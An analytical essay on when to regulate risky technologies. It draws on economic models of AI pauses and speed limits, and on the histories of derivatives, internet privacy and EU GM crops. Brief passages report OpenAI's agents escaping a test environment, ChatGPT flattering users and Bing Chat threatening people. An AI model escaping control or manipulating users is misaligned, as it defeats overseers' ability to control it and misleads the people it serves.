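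In the worked example, the value of a small trial depends heavily on how likely it is to reveal a danger. A tenth of the economy tries the irreversible technology in the first period, with gains and losses in proportion. If the trial is certain to reveal any danger, it is worth 9.05, nearly as much as the informative halt. But if the chance of revealing a danger equals the share of the economy in the trial, as Gans assumed, a clean result from a tenth of the economy is too little evidence to justify expansion. The best trial would then cover about 84 percent of the economy and be worth 5.3, hardly more than deploying everywhere at once.

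Gans was mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and said that AI's critics were mostly raising harms with recent precedents. His case for acceleration is reasonable for harms of that size, but not for catastrophes society could not reverse. He also noted that laboratory study works well for drugs and buildings but less well when people change their behaviour in response to a product.

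In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) describe a scheme in which the regulator decides whether a developer may release a system at once or must first test it in a controlled experiment. After an experiment, the regulator either allows public release or withdraws the system. They find that a tax on expected harm works less well, because people disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what developers expect.

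### Speed limits for developers who know more

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. A company expands a technology in irreversible steps. Each step reveals something about the dangers, and the passage of time may do so too. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but cares less about harm to others, or gains more than its share if all goes well.

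Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may expand by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the point where it would stop if it controlled the expansion and had only its own information, then revises the cap as more information arrives. This policy guarantees the best worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however much it favours risk. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway.

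The policy works because the company wants to expand faster than the public should want it to. If the company expands more slowly than the cap allows, it has a reason the public would probably share, such as an undisclosed bad test result. If it wants to expand faster, the cap stops it. A regulator can therefore set a useful limit while knowing less than the company, which weakens the claim that officials must know as much as developers before restricting them. The regulator still needs to know enough to choose the cap, and Koh and Sanguanmoo do not settle where the cap should be, who should set it or how anyone would enforce it.

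In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published the best-known proposal for a halt, a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that, with hindsight, the call "seems premature", because stronger systems have not done significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them.

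The first of these reasons is weak. In the worked example, a government that deployed a permanent technology without waiting would find it safe 95 times out of 100, even though an informative halt was the better choice. A good outcome is therefore weak evidence that the decision was wise. Koh and Sanguanmoo also finished this version on June 2, 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment, so they could not have considered the escape. Their second reason is stronger. If people learned about the dangers mainly by building more powerful models, they would have learned less in six months without building any. But the letter asked developers to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, and nobody knows how good those would have been.

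### What a pause has to achieve

Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks how productive safety research must be for a pause to work. (Gan, of Texas A&M University, is not the economist Gans.) In the paper, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. The regulator also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival cannot take the lead.

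The scenario is based on judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends, 18 months later at full speed, with AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Without any safety research, the final system's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so it would have to halve almost six times. Gan estimates that even with all of a company's computing power devoted to safety, this would take at least 17.2 of the 30 months the deadline allows. If safety research proves less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

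One policy that can keep options open is to do only safety research for a year and then follow the original development plan. A company's computing power quadruples in that year, so the plan needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can keep supporting safety research. The policy works if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the probability of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services.

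Gan also gives a formula for the value of a short pause, per month:

value = mA − w.

Here m is the share of all later danger that a month's safety research removes, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running the existing model for that month. At the start of the scenario, mA − w is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or about 0.117. It is negative from month 15.9 onward, because by then the existing model has become dangerous and little danger remains for research to reduce. If research achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds risk.

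A later pause might allow better research, because researchers could study stronger models and get help from them. Gan tested a case in which research became three times as productive by the end while half of the early knowledge went out of date. The best time for a year-long pause moved from the start to month 9, but pausing then lowered the probability of catastrophe by only three percentage points more than pausing at the start. In this scenario, the date of the pause matters much less than whether safety research works.

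All of this rests on a forecasting group's worked example, and Gan says the numbers are not estimates. Nobody has measured m. The formula is still useful for judging a real delay, such as the six weeks or more that Anthropic announced in November. The value of that delay depends on what Anthropic's researchers do in that time and how much danger their work removes.

### Can anyone take AI back?

These models reach different conclusions mainly because their assumptions differ about two facts. One is whether people can undo a deployment, which for AI depends on how the company releases its AI model.

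A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and reversed it within days. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw it, because anyone may have copied them. The model that Jeff Bezos unveiled for Amazon in November has published weights. A company also cannot stop a system if it doesn't know the system has escaped, as happened at OpenAI in July.

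Users can also make an AI system hard to withdraw once they depend on it, which is the control horn of the Collingridge dilemma. When OpenAI replaced an older model, GPT-4o, in August 2025, so many customers complained that it brought the model back for subscribers within days. Those customers had lost only a familiar chatbot and had a newer one to use instead. A hospital that had dismissed the staff who used to do an AI system's work would find it much harder to give the system up.

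Gans suggests that governments fund research into several designs of AI, so that an alternative is available if the leading one proves harmful. He cites nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactor and the industry then found it hard to change.

There is currently no good measurement of how reversible AI is. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed their figure of one half. A government could get a better one by asking a sample of hospitals, banks and schools to work without AI for a week each year, and recording how many managed it and how much it cost them. If the cost rose steeply from year to year, correcting mistakes would soon become expensive, and the case for examining AI early would be stronger. If the cost stayed low, Gans's advice to learn from use would be sound for those institutions. These drills would not measure the reversibility of published or stolen weights,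 which regulators should treat as irreversible from the start.

### Does the knowledge come from use or from study?

The other factual dispute is about how people learn of AI's dangers, and the evidence is mixed. Researchers can find some dangers through study, without waiting for an attack. Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 against misuse for weapons because of tests it ran before release, and Britain's AI Security Institute measured how long experts needed to get round a model's safeguards.

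Other faults appeared only once people were using the products. OpenAI had tested the flattering version of ChatGPT, including on a small group of users, and the results looked good. Microsoft learned from the public that Bing Chat threatened people. Both cases support Bengio and colleagues' doubts about tests before release and fit Gans's view that laboratory work misses harms that come from how people respond to a product.

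People also learn by building. A ban on release lets most research continue, because researchers can still study unreleased models, while a ban on training limits them to models that already exist. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat development and deployment alike as ways to expand a technology. Development can indeed be dangerous too, since OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, but a regulator who wants to learn has good reason to treat the two separately.

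Learning from use works only if small failures come first, as the flattery and the threats did. The first clear sign of an engineered pathogen might be an epidemic, so studying that kind of harm beforehand is the only acceptable way to learn about it, even if it is a poor one.

Researchers could measure how much testing before release misses. They would collect serious faults discovered after release and give new testers the original models, with the same time and access as the first testers but no hint of what to look for. If the new testers found most of the faults, longer testing before release would be worth the delay. If they found few, governments would learn more from gradual releases that companies could reverse. Researchers should separate the results by type of harm, since testers might be good at finding dangerous knowledge but bad at predicting how large numbers of lonely users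 will respond to a chatbot. The test would work best with faults that the testers had not read about, which compulsory incident reports could supply.

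## Which mistake has cost more: acting late or acting early?

The figures in economic models of waiting are mostly assumptions, but past government decisions about other inventions provide some measured costs. Three cases come up often. The United States left most financial derivatives unregulated until an insurer that had sold them nearly collapsed in 2008. It also left the early commercial internet largely alone, and American companies came to dominate it. The European Union (EU) stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops for more than five years, and scientists have since found little of the harm that people feared.

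### A request for comment

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat. In a swap, a common derivative, two parties agree to exchange payments. A company with a variable-rate loan might pay a bank a fixed rate and receive a variable one, to protect itself against rising interest rates. Futures, an older derivative, trade on exchanges that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees. Banks and companies arrange swaps privately, or "over the counter", and in 1993 the CFTC exempted most swaps from its rules.

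In May 1998 the CFTC's chair, Brooksley Born, asked whether the exemptions still made sense. The agency's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) cites an industry survey in which outstanding contracts had reached a notional value of $28.7 trillion, two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994. Notional value is the sum used to calculate the parties' payments, so it overstates the money at stake; the market value was closer to $860 billion. Government auditors had also identified 360 substantial losses among users of derivatives.

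The CFTC took about the lightest measure available when it invited comments on whether dealers should have to register, hold capital, keep records and report their trades. It proposed no rules, said it had "no preconceived result in mind" and left every existing exemption in force. Any restrictions it later adopted would apply only to new contracts.

Officials had already pressed Born at a meeting in April, according to POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, which draws on Clinton administration papers. On the day the CFTC issued its questions, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission chairman Arthur Levitt expressed "grave concerns" in a statement and questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction (Treasury Department, 1998). In June they asked Congress to temporarily bar the agency from writing new rules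 on swaps.

### Legal certainty and sophisticated traders

Rubin's deputy, Lawrence Summers, defended this request to senators in July. *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee* began with the law, which required futures to trade on an exchange. The CFTC could exempt most contracts, but not futures based on certain securities, including company shares. If swaps were futures, private swaps based on those securities might be illegal, and a party that lost money on one could refuse to pay. The CFTC implied that swaps were futures by asking how it should regulate them.

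SIA (1998), a trade group for securities firms, also told the CFTC that the agency lacked jurisdiction and that Congress had reserved the decision for itself. The legal worry was reasonable, since a contract is little use if a court may refuse to enforce it. But Congress could have removed the doubt by declaring swaps lawful and then deciding separately who should supervise them.

Opponents also feared losing business to London. The Treasury Department repeated the industry's claim that earlier legal doubts had driven much of the American swaps trade abroad. Summers said business was starting to leave again, but his evidence was anecdotal, such as a software company that had reportedly chosen Britain because American regulation looked unstable.

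He argued against regulation itself on the grounds that most of the traders were large financial institutions, which he called "eminently capable of protecting themselves" from fraud and from partners who could not pay. He thought anyone who wanted more regulation had to show the need for it.

Complexity played a small part in this. Summers did call the issues "enormously complicated and difficult", but he was arguing that Congress should study them before the CFTC acted. Representative Jim Leach, an Iowa Republican who chaired the House Banking Committee, came closer to the competence argument. InvestmentNews reports his view that the CFTC, set up mainly to oversee farm commodities, had less financial expertise than the banking and securities regulators. His objection to that one agency implied that other officials understood derivatives well enough. Leach also warned against upsetting markets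 "in the guise of formal inquiries".

Gensler (2010), in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, later listed five reasons people had given for not regulating derivatives: traders were sophisticated, dealers were already regulated in their other business, markets would discipline themselves, contracts were too customised to trade centrally, and regulation would push the business overseas. None of the five was that government could not understand the products. Gensler was a Treasury official in the late 1990s and was running the CFTC when he testified, so he knew the debate from both sides.

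Officials waited to regulate derivatives because they believed that the traders understood them, so the case is a poor example of lawmakers waiting because a subject was too hard. The officials' reasoning was closer to Senator Ron Johnson's view in 2026 that AI is a matter for its creators.

### How Congress made the wait permanent

A warning came in September 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that held derivatives with a notional value of more than $1 trillion, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a meeting at which fourteen banks and brokers put in $3.6 billion to save it. The next month Congress barred the CFTC for six months from writing new swap rules. Senator Richard Lugar later told a Senate Agriculture Committee hearing that the fund's troubles and the CFTC's questions had led him and a House colleague to ask for a study by the President's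 Working Group, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC.

Born left office in 1999, and that November her successor signed *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. The group unanimously recommended excluding private deals between sophisticated parties from the law the CFTC enforces. The report put the notional value of the world market at $80 trillion, using a broader count than the CFTC had. It also proposed removing legal obstacles to clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and pay if one defaults, but it would not have required anyone to use them. The report acknowledged that regulation might become necessary later.

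Congress followed the group's general approach in December 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*. The Act removed most federal power to regulate swaps and overrode some state laws. Insurance Journal (2011) reports that state insurance regulators therefore could not supervise the swaps sold by the insurer American International Group (AIG), although these worked much like insurance. If regulation later became necessary, officials would have to persuade Congress to pass another law. A legislature that wants to keep its options open should leave officials the power to act on what it learns.

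### AIG and the disputed share of blame

The swaps that ruined AIG were credit default swaps, in which the seller receives regular payments and promises to cover the loss if a loan or bond goes bad. Gensler testified that the notional value of all such swaps rose from just under $10 trillion in 2004 to about $60 trillion at the end of 2007. AIG's peaked at $527 billion. Some of AIG's swaps covered securities built from risky American mortgages, and no rule required AIG to set aside capital against them.

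When AIG's credit rating fell in September 2008, its customers could demand tens of billions of dollars in collateral to back its promises. AIG did not have the money. The government eventually committed more than $180 billion to AIG, which passed $60 billion of the first $90 billion on to other financial institutions.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to find the causes of the crisis, concluded in 2011 that over-the-counter derivatives had "contributed significantly" to it and called the 2000 Act "a key turning point". Credit default swaps made investors more willing to buy risky mortgage securities. They also let people place several bets on the same mortgages, so that one default caused several losses. When the crisis came, nobody could see which firms owed money to which. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the New York Fed was still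 trying to find out how much other firms stood to lose on Lehman's derivatives. If dealers had been reporting their trades since about 2000, it could have had the answer much sooner.

Born (2011), who had served on the commission, blamed decades of deregulation and a failure to regulate new markets and products. Greenspan and Levitt also came to accept that leaving credit default swaps unregulated had contributed to the crisis. GAO's *Understanding Derivatives One Swap at a Time* (2018) takes the same view, citing AIG and Lehman as examples.

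According to HousingWire, the commission's six Democrats voted for its report and all four Republicans dissented. In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, three of the dissenters, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), rejected the claim that derivatives caused the crisis. They argued that repackaging a mortgage doesn't change its total risk, and blamed people for lending carelessly, rating bad securities as safe and betting whole firms on house prices. They said that interest-rate swaps and other derivatives unconnected with credit played no meaningful part, and that large banks also failed in Europe, often under stricter regulation. But they accepted that complexity made it harder for investors to judge the risks, and that ineffective regulation was partly to blame for AIG's failure.

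Their comparison with Europe cannot show whether rules on swaps would have helped. Europe had stricter banking rules, but Gensler said he knew of no major country that had directly regulated over-the-counter derivatives in nearly thirty years. More than 70 percent of AIG's credit swaps by value went mainly to European banks, which used them to reduce the capital they had to hold.

Peter Wallison of the American Enterprise Institute dissented separately, calling American housing policy the "sine qua non" of the crisis because it had led to 27 million risky loans (HousingWire, *Wallison singles out US housing policy causing financial crisis*). Wallison (2011) also complained in *Dissenting Statement* that Congress had passed a sweeping financial reform in 2010 without waiting for the commission to explain what had gone wrong.

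Even at AIG, derivatives caused only part of the damage. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says AIG lost comparable amounts on mortgage investments that were not derivatives. Hester Peirce also describes the company as exposed to mortgage securities in several ways. AIG had lent out bonds belonging to its insurance businesses and invested the cash it received in mortgage securities. McDonald and Paulson put its total loss in 2008 at $99.3 billion. They also tested the belief that AIG's property bets would have paid in full without the panic, and found that the securities had really lost value.

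The rescue is a bad measure of what the mistake cost, because the government got its money back and made a profit of about $23 billion. In a separate 2013 report, GAO estimated that the crisis itself cost the United States from several trillion dollars to more than $10 trillion in lost output. Nobody has worked out how much of that loss the rules Born was considering would have prevented. The CFTC would have had to turn its questions into capital rules, apply them to AIG's London office and enforce them during a boom. AIG did have a federal supervisor, which failed to restrain it, and the commission said regulators in general had "ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it".

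If the rules would have saved an expected 1 percent of a $10 trillion loss, waiting cost $100 billion. But America might have lost business to London by acting earlier. Congress began regulating swaps in 2010, and in 2018 fifteen American banks still held derivatives with a notional value of about $176 trillion, according to GAO. This is some evidence that the fears about London were overdone, though other countries had tightened their rules at about the same time, so traders had fewer places to go. Waiting was probably the more expensive choice. Stopping the inquiry is the hardest part of the decision to defend, because the inquiry would have cost so little.

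### Leaving the internet to companies

The best case for waiting comes from the same administration. In July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Its first two principles were that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade. One reason was the pace of change. Electronic payments, for example, were changing so quickly that detailed rules would be hard to get right and might do harm. The White House waited only on some subjects and legislated on others, since it wanted governments to enforce contracts and protect copyright.

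Online privacy was one area where the US government held off on regulating. It preferred that companies regulate themselves, but warned that it would come under pressure to step in if they failed. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, surveyed about 1,400 websites. More than 85 percent collected personal information, but only 14 percent told visitors anything about what they did with it. Congress passed a law that year to protect the privacy of children under 13. When the FTC surveyed websites again in 2000, only a fifth of those in its random sample at least partly followed all four practices it considered fair, which were giving people notice, choice, access to their data and security. A majority of its commissioners asked Congress for a general privacy law. Congress didn't pass one, and the FTC's next chairman dropped the request in 2001.

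Early scrutiny thus worked as intended. Officials measured the problem cheaply and published the results without slowing anyone down. But the 1997 warning had no effect, because Congress had not decided in advance what result would count as failure or what would follow from it.

Supporters credit the policy of restraint with the growth of American online business. Online retail sales were about $5 billion in the last quarter of 1999 and roughly $1.2 trillion in all of 2024. People in Europe and China shop online too, so growth alone is weak evidence for the policy. "How Law Made Silicon Valley" (2014), by the law professor Anupam Chander, argues more convincingly that American companies pulled ahead of foreign ones because American law exposed them to less liability for what users posted or copied and placed fewer limits on their use of personal data. America also had more venture capital,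 strong universities and a single large market, and the effects of these advantages are hard to separate from those of the law.

Studies of later privacy rules give a clearer idea of the benefits of restraint. Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker (2011) found that after European countries restricted the tracking of users, online advertisements became about 65 percent less effective at changing what people said they would buy. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store around the time the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. About a third of the apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. These effects are large, although a count of apps doesn't show how many had been misusing data. In 1997, similar rules would have affected an industry made up mostly of small firms.

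Critics say that regulatory restraint lasted long after the industry had matured. Shoshana Zuboff, in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), argues that Google and then Facebook grew rich from detailed records of people's behaviour, which they had learned to collect before the law addressed the practice. In December 2020 the FTC ordered nine social media and video companies to explain how they gathered and used personal data, using a power it already had when Facebook opened to the general public in 2006. Its staff reported in 2024 that the companies had conducted vast surveillance of their users and that self-regulation had failed.

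There is also some evidence of harm that White House officials could not have predicted in 1997, seven years before Facebook existed. Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different dates and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. The effect was about a fifth as large as the effect of losing a job. A regulator with access to the company's own research could have found this out much earlier than 2022.

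On balance, the 1997 decision looks sound. The possible harms were spread out and mostly gradual, and detailed rules would probably have been a poor fit for the later internet. The mistake was to stop examining the industry once it had changed.

### Europe's halt on new GM crops

The first cargoes of GM soya from America reached Europe in 1996. That March the British government had admitted, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. People were therefore sceptical of official assurances about GM food. They worried about new allergens and poisons in food, genes spreading to wild plants, harm to wildlife, and weeds that no herbicide could kill. In May 1999 *Nature* published a laboratory study in which 44 percent of monarch butterfly caterpillars died within four days of eating leaves dusted with pollen from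 an insect-resistant maize.

A month later Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. The EU had approved no GM products since October 1998, and it approved none until May 2004, when it allowed a type of sweetcorn. Products that already had approval stayed on sale, so European farmers went on feeding American GM soya to their animals.

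Most of the safety evidence since then has contradicted the fears. Field studies in 2001 found that monarchs were rarely exposed to enough of the pollen to harm them. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed more than 130 research projects it had funded and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reached a similar conclusion about food in 2016. Their committee compared trends in cancer, obesity and other conditions in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with trends in Western Europe, where people had eaten very little. This comparison was possible partly because Europe had held back on GM food. The committee found no difference that GM food would explain.

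Some of the environmental worries were justified. Farmers spray the herbicide glyphosate on many GM crops, and the Academies called the weeds that have evolved resistance to it a major agricultural problem. In Britain, researchers used the halt to plant GM and ordinary varieties of several crops side by side, on about 60 fields per crop. They reported in 2003 that GM beet and oilseed rape left fewer weeds and seeds for wildlife than the ordinary varieties, while GM maize left more. These differences came from the herbicides used with the crops and had little to do with genetic modification itself.

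The delay cost Europe's farmers money. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies from around the world and found that GM crops had, on average, raised yields by 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent, while cutting chemical pesticide use by 37 percent. The gains were larger in poor countries than in rich ones. Julian Park and colleagues (2011) estimated that European farmers were forgoing between €443 million and €929 million a year. At that rate, the total over the five and a half years of the halt would be between €2.4 billion and €5.1 billion, though the actual loss was probably smaller because some of the crops in the estimate were not ready in 1999.

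Matty Demont and colleagues (2004) applied the economics of option value to the halt. They calculated that keeping GM sugar beet out of the EU cost about €169 million a year in lost benefits. Because some damage to wildlife might be irreversible, they also calculated that waiting would be justified if that damage was worth at least about €1 a year per household. Many Europeans would have paid that to avoid a risk to the countryside. This makes the halt look less foolish than the safety evidence alone does, although the calculation covers only one crop and treats the value of the wildlife as unknown.

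There was also harm outside Europe. During a food shortage in 2002, Zambia refused American maize that might have been genetically modified. Its government cited health risks and the danger that GM seed would spread and hurt its farm exports to Europe. It is hard to say how much the European halt contributed to that decision, but counting only European farm incomes leaves out the Zambians who were short of food and had the most to lose.

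The halt also continued after the reasons for it were gone. The labelling and tracing rules took effect in April 2004, but European governments still rarely agreed to let farmers grow a new GM crop. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the EU had caused "undue delay" in deciding on applications, though it did not rule on whether the products were safe. In 2015 the EU allowed each country to opt out of growing GM crops, and most did.

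Defenders of the halt say that safety was only part of the dispute. Claire Marris and colleagues (2001) ran 55 discussion groups in five European countries and found that participants wanted to know who had decided that GM crops were needed, who would benefit, why nobody had consulted them and whether they could trust the authorities to keep watch. They were not demanding zero risk. Labelling addressed some of these concerns by letting shoppers refuse GM food for any reason. The halt gave the EU time to write the labelling rules, though the EU could have written them while still approving crops. The halt did not win people over, and a 2010 survey for the European Commission found about three opponents of GM food for every supporter.

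Consent is a good reason for labels and consultation but a weaker reason for refusing approval altogether, since shoppers can use a label to avoid a product without stopping others from buying it. The argument for refusal is stronger when a crop spreads its pollen, because a farmer who rejects GM maize may find it growing in the field anyway.

### Comparing the three decisions

| | Derivatives | Early internet | GM crops in the EU |
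|---|---|---|---|
| Worst realistic harm | Financial crisis | Lasting loss of privacy, harm to users | Damage to health or wildlife |
| Reversible? | Markets recover, many families do not | Rules can change, but copied data cannot be recalled | Farmers can stop planting, but genes may persist in wild plants |
| Examination | Congress halted the CFTC's inquiry, then other officials took part in a short study | Surveys in 1998 and 2000, then little for years | Extensive, including field trials |
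| Restriction | Congress barred most of it | Few limits, mainly for children | No new approvals for five and a half years |
| Estimated cost of the mistake | Unknown share of several trillion dollars or more | No agreed figure | Up to about €0.9 billion a year for farmers |

On these figures, acting late cost more. If rules on derivatives had prevented even 0.1% of a $10 trillion loss, they would have saved more than the European halt cost farmers in five and a half years. The comparison is uneven because the American figure covers a whole economy and the European one covers only farm incomes. Even so, the European losses would have to be many times larger than estimated to match those of a financial crisis.

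Examination did little damage in any of the three cases. The FTC's surveys and Britain's field trials produced useful knowledge. Cambridge's review of recombinant DNA research, which came with a short moratorium, had much the same result. Summers would count the CFTC's request as an exception because it cast doubt on existing contracts. An agency can avoid this problem by having the legislature confirm that the contracts are valid before the agency starts asking questions. A similar step might let regulators examine AI products without alarming the firms that already depend on them.

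None of these harms was a catastrophe that society couldn't recover from. The financial crisis came nearest, but Congress could still pass a law in response in 2010. If acting late did serious harm even in these cases, it would be worse in an unrecoverable catastrophe. But the three cases don't show how often warnings of such a catastrophe turn out to be true.

### Why famous cases mislead

People remember a case because something striking happened. Those who favour early action cite asbestos and leaded petrol, while those who favour waiting cite the red flag laws. Each side can list many such cases without describing a typical warning.

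In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a set of studies of hazards that governments had acted on too slowly. For a second volume in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for the opposite mistake. They collected 88 cases that various writers had called false alarms and judged that only four were cases of governments regulating a risk that turned out not to exist. In many of the others, the risk was real, the evidence was still unsettled, or nobody had regulated anything. The finding is a good reason to check lists of false alarms, but it doesn't show that false alarms are rare, because the 88 cases were examples that writers had chosen and not a full record of warnings.

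Successful precautions are easy to miss. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she found the safety data inadequate. Doctors elsewhere prescribed it, and about 10,000 children were born with severe defects. If every country had refused the drug, there would have been no victims, and Kelsey might be remembered as an official who kept a harmless sleeping pill off the market. Inventions that a rule prevented are just as easy to miss, because they never had customers who could describe their benefits.

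Knowing the outcome also distorts how people judge the decision. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, giving different groups different endings, and asked everyone how likely each ending had been. People who had been told an ending rated it as more likely than others did, even when it was false. Readers who know about AIG will likewise find Born's questions more obviously right than a fair-minded senator would have in 1998.

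### What a fair test would need

Suppose that a share p of credible warnings prove true. Let H be the average loss that early action would have avoided in those cases, after subtracting its cost, and C the average cost of acting on a warning that proves false. Early action is then the better policy if

pH > (1 − p)C.

If one warning in twenty is true, acting early is justified only when the harm from ignoring a true warning (H) is more than 19 times the cost of acting on a false one (C). A collection containing only disasters sets p, the share of warnings that are true, at 1, so it will always favour acting. A collection containing only false alarms sets p at 0. Neither can be used to estimate p, which is the number a legislature most needs.

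Researchers would therefore have to start from the warnings. They could list every technology that an official body or a group of recognised experts publicly warned about between, say, 1950 and 2000, and draw a random sample. Jonathan Wiener and colleagues did something similar in *The Reality of Precaution* (2011). They drew 100 risks at random from a list of nearly 3,000 and compared how strictly the United States and Europe had regulated them since 1970. The two were close to equal, with only a slight shift towards greater European caution, although famous disputes such as the one over GM crops had made Europe seem to have become far more cautious. The study measured how strict the rules were, so researchers would still have to measure what happened after the warnings.

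To guard against hindsight, one team should record what people knew at the time of each warning and what the government did, without seeing the outcome. A second team should measure the harm and the lost benefits after a fixed period, perhaps twenty years, including those in other countries. Where possible, they should compare places that made different choices about the same technology, as the National Academies did with GM food. They should also assess examination separately from restriction. Suppose a typical inquiry costs a hundredth as much as a typical ban, and one warning in twenty is true. An inquiry is then worth holding if it saves, on average, at least a fifth of the cost of a ban in each true case. This calculation depends on how often inquiries led anyone to act in time, which the historical record could show.

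Warnings of human extinction would need separate treatment. Every such warning in the sample would be either false or unresolved, because no researchers would be alive to count one that came true. Humanity's survival so far would therefore be weaker evidence about those warnings than twenty years without observed harm would be about a food additive.

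## How credible must a warning of catastrophe be?

If a possible loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it can seem to justify acting. About 8 billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone has the same expected death toll as an event certain to kill eight people. Anyone who wants attention can exploit this arithmetic by describing a bigger disaster. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary robber who has no weapon but threatens to kill people by magic. However unlikely his victim thinks the threat is, he can name enough deaths to outweigh that doubt.

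*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the bigger the possible disaster, the less credible a warning should have to be. To keep this principle from prohibiting almost everything, it recommends considering who is raising the concern. That helps only if legislators can distinguish credible warnings from baseless claims of enormous disaster.

### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, formulated the problem mathematically while studying climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that the expected loss from some catastrophes has no upper limit, a result he called the "dismal theorem". The argument has four steps.

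1. The less people have, the more each further loss hurts them.
2. Extreme disasters are so rare that nobody can learn their probability from experience.
3. A careful forecaster who allows for this ignorance will give extreme disasters a higher probability.
4. As the imagined disaster grows, its harm rises faster than its probability falls, so including worse and worse cases keeps adding to the expected loss.

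Forecasters often describe an uncertain quantity with a bell curve, on which extreme values almost never occur. But they have to estimate the width of the curve from past data, and the true width may be greater than their estimate. Averaging over the possible widths produces a curve with "fat tails", on which extreme values are still rare but much more likely than on the bell curve.

In Weitzman's model, the probability of a disaster of size s falls as a power of s, while the harm grows exponentially. Suppose the probability is proportional to 1/s⁴ and the harm to eˢ. A disaster of size 20 is then 16 times less likely than one of size 10 but about 22,000 times as harmful. Doubling the size again, to 40, makes it another 16 times less likely and about 485 million times as harmful.

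Real losses have a limit, since a civilisation can end only once. Weitzman therefore capped the harm, basing the cap on how much people would give up to make the end of civilisation less likely. The answer then depends on the cap, which no experiment can determine. If people value civilisation's survival at 1,000 times their consumption, they should be willing to give up 83 percent of what they consume to remove a 0.5 percent chance that civilisation ends. If they value its survival at 100 times, which is roughly how they value their own lives, the figure is 33 percent.

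Weitzman objected to economists who treat small, uncertain probabilities as zero, but he wanted people to judge each danger by what they know about it. Asteroids and genetically modified crops worried him less than climate change. Astronomers know roughly how often asteroids hit the Earth, and countless mutations have already occurred in nature, with only the fittest surviving. He knew of nothing comparable that would limit the damage from rapid warming. He listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible nightmares without examining them. His approach suggests asking whether anything people know about AI limits the harm it could do. People have no experience of systems more capable than humans from which to set such a limit.

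### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman's theorem holds only under limited conditions. He still credited Weitzman with an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions.

A year later, Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, showed that one of its assumptions, that harm becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero, has absurd consequences. Under that assumption, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely the impact is, even if its probability begins with a million zeros after the decimal point. Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

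Nordhaus also showed that fat tails make the expected loss infinite only if people dislike risk very strongly. He examined falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that the theorem would require a coefficient of risk aversion of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. This is weak evidence about extinction, because every country in the sample had survivors, and other countries could trade with them or send help.

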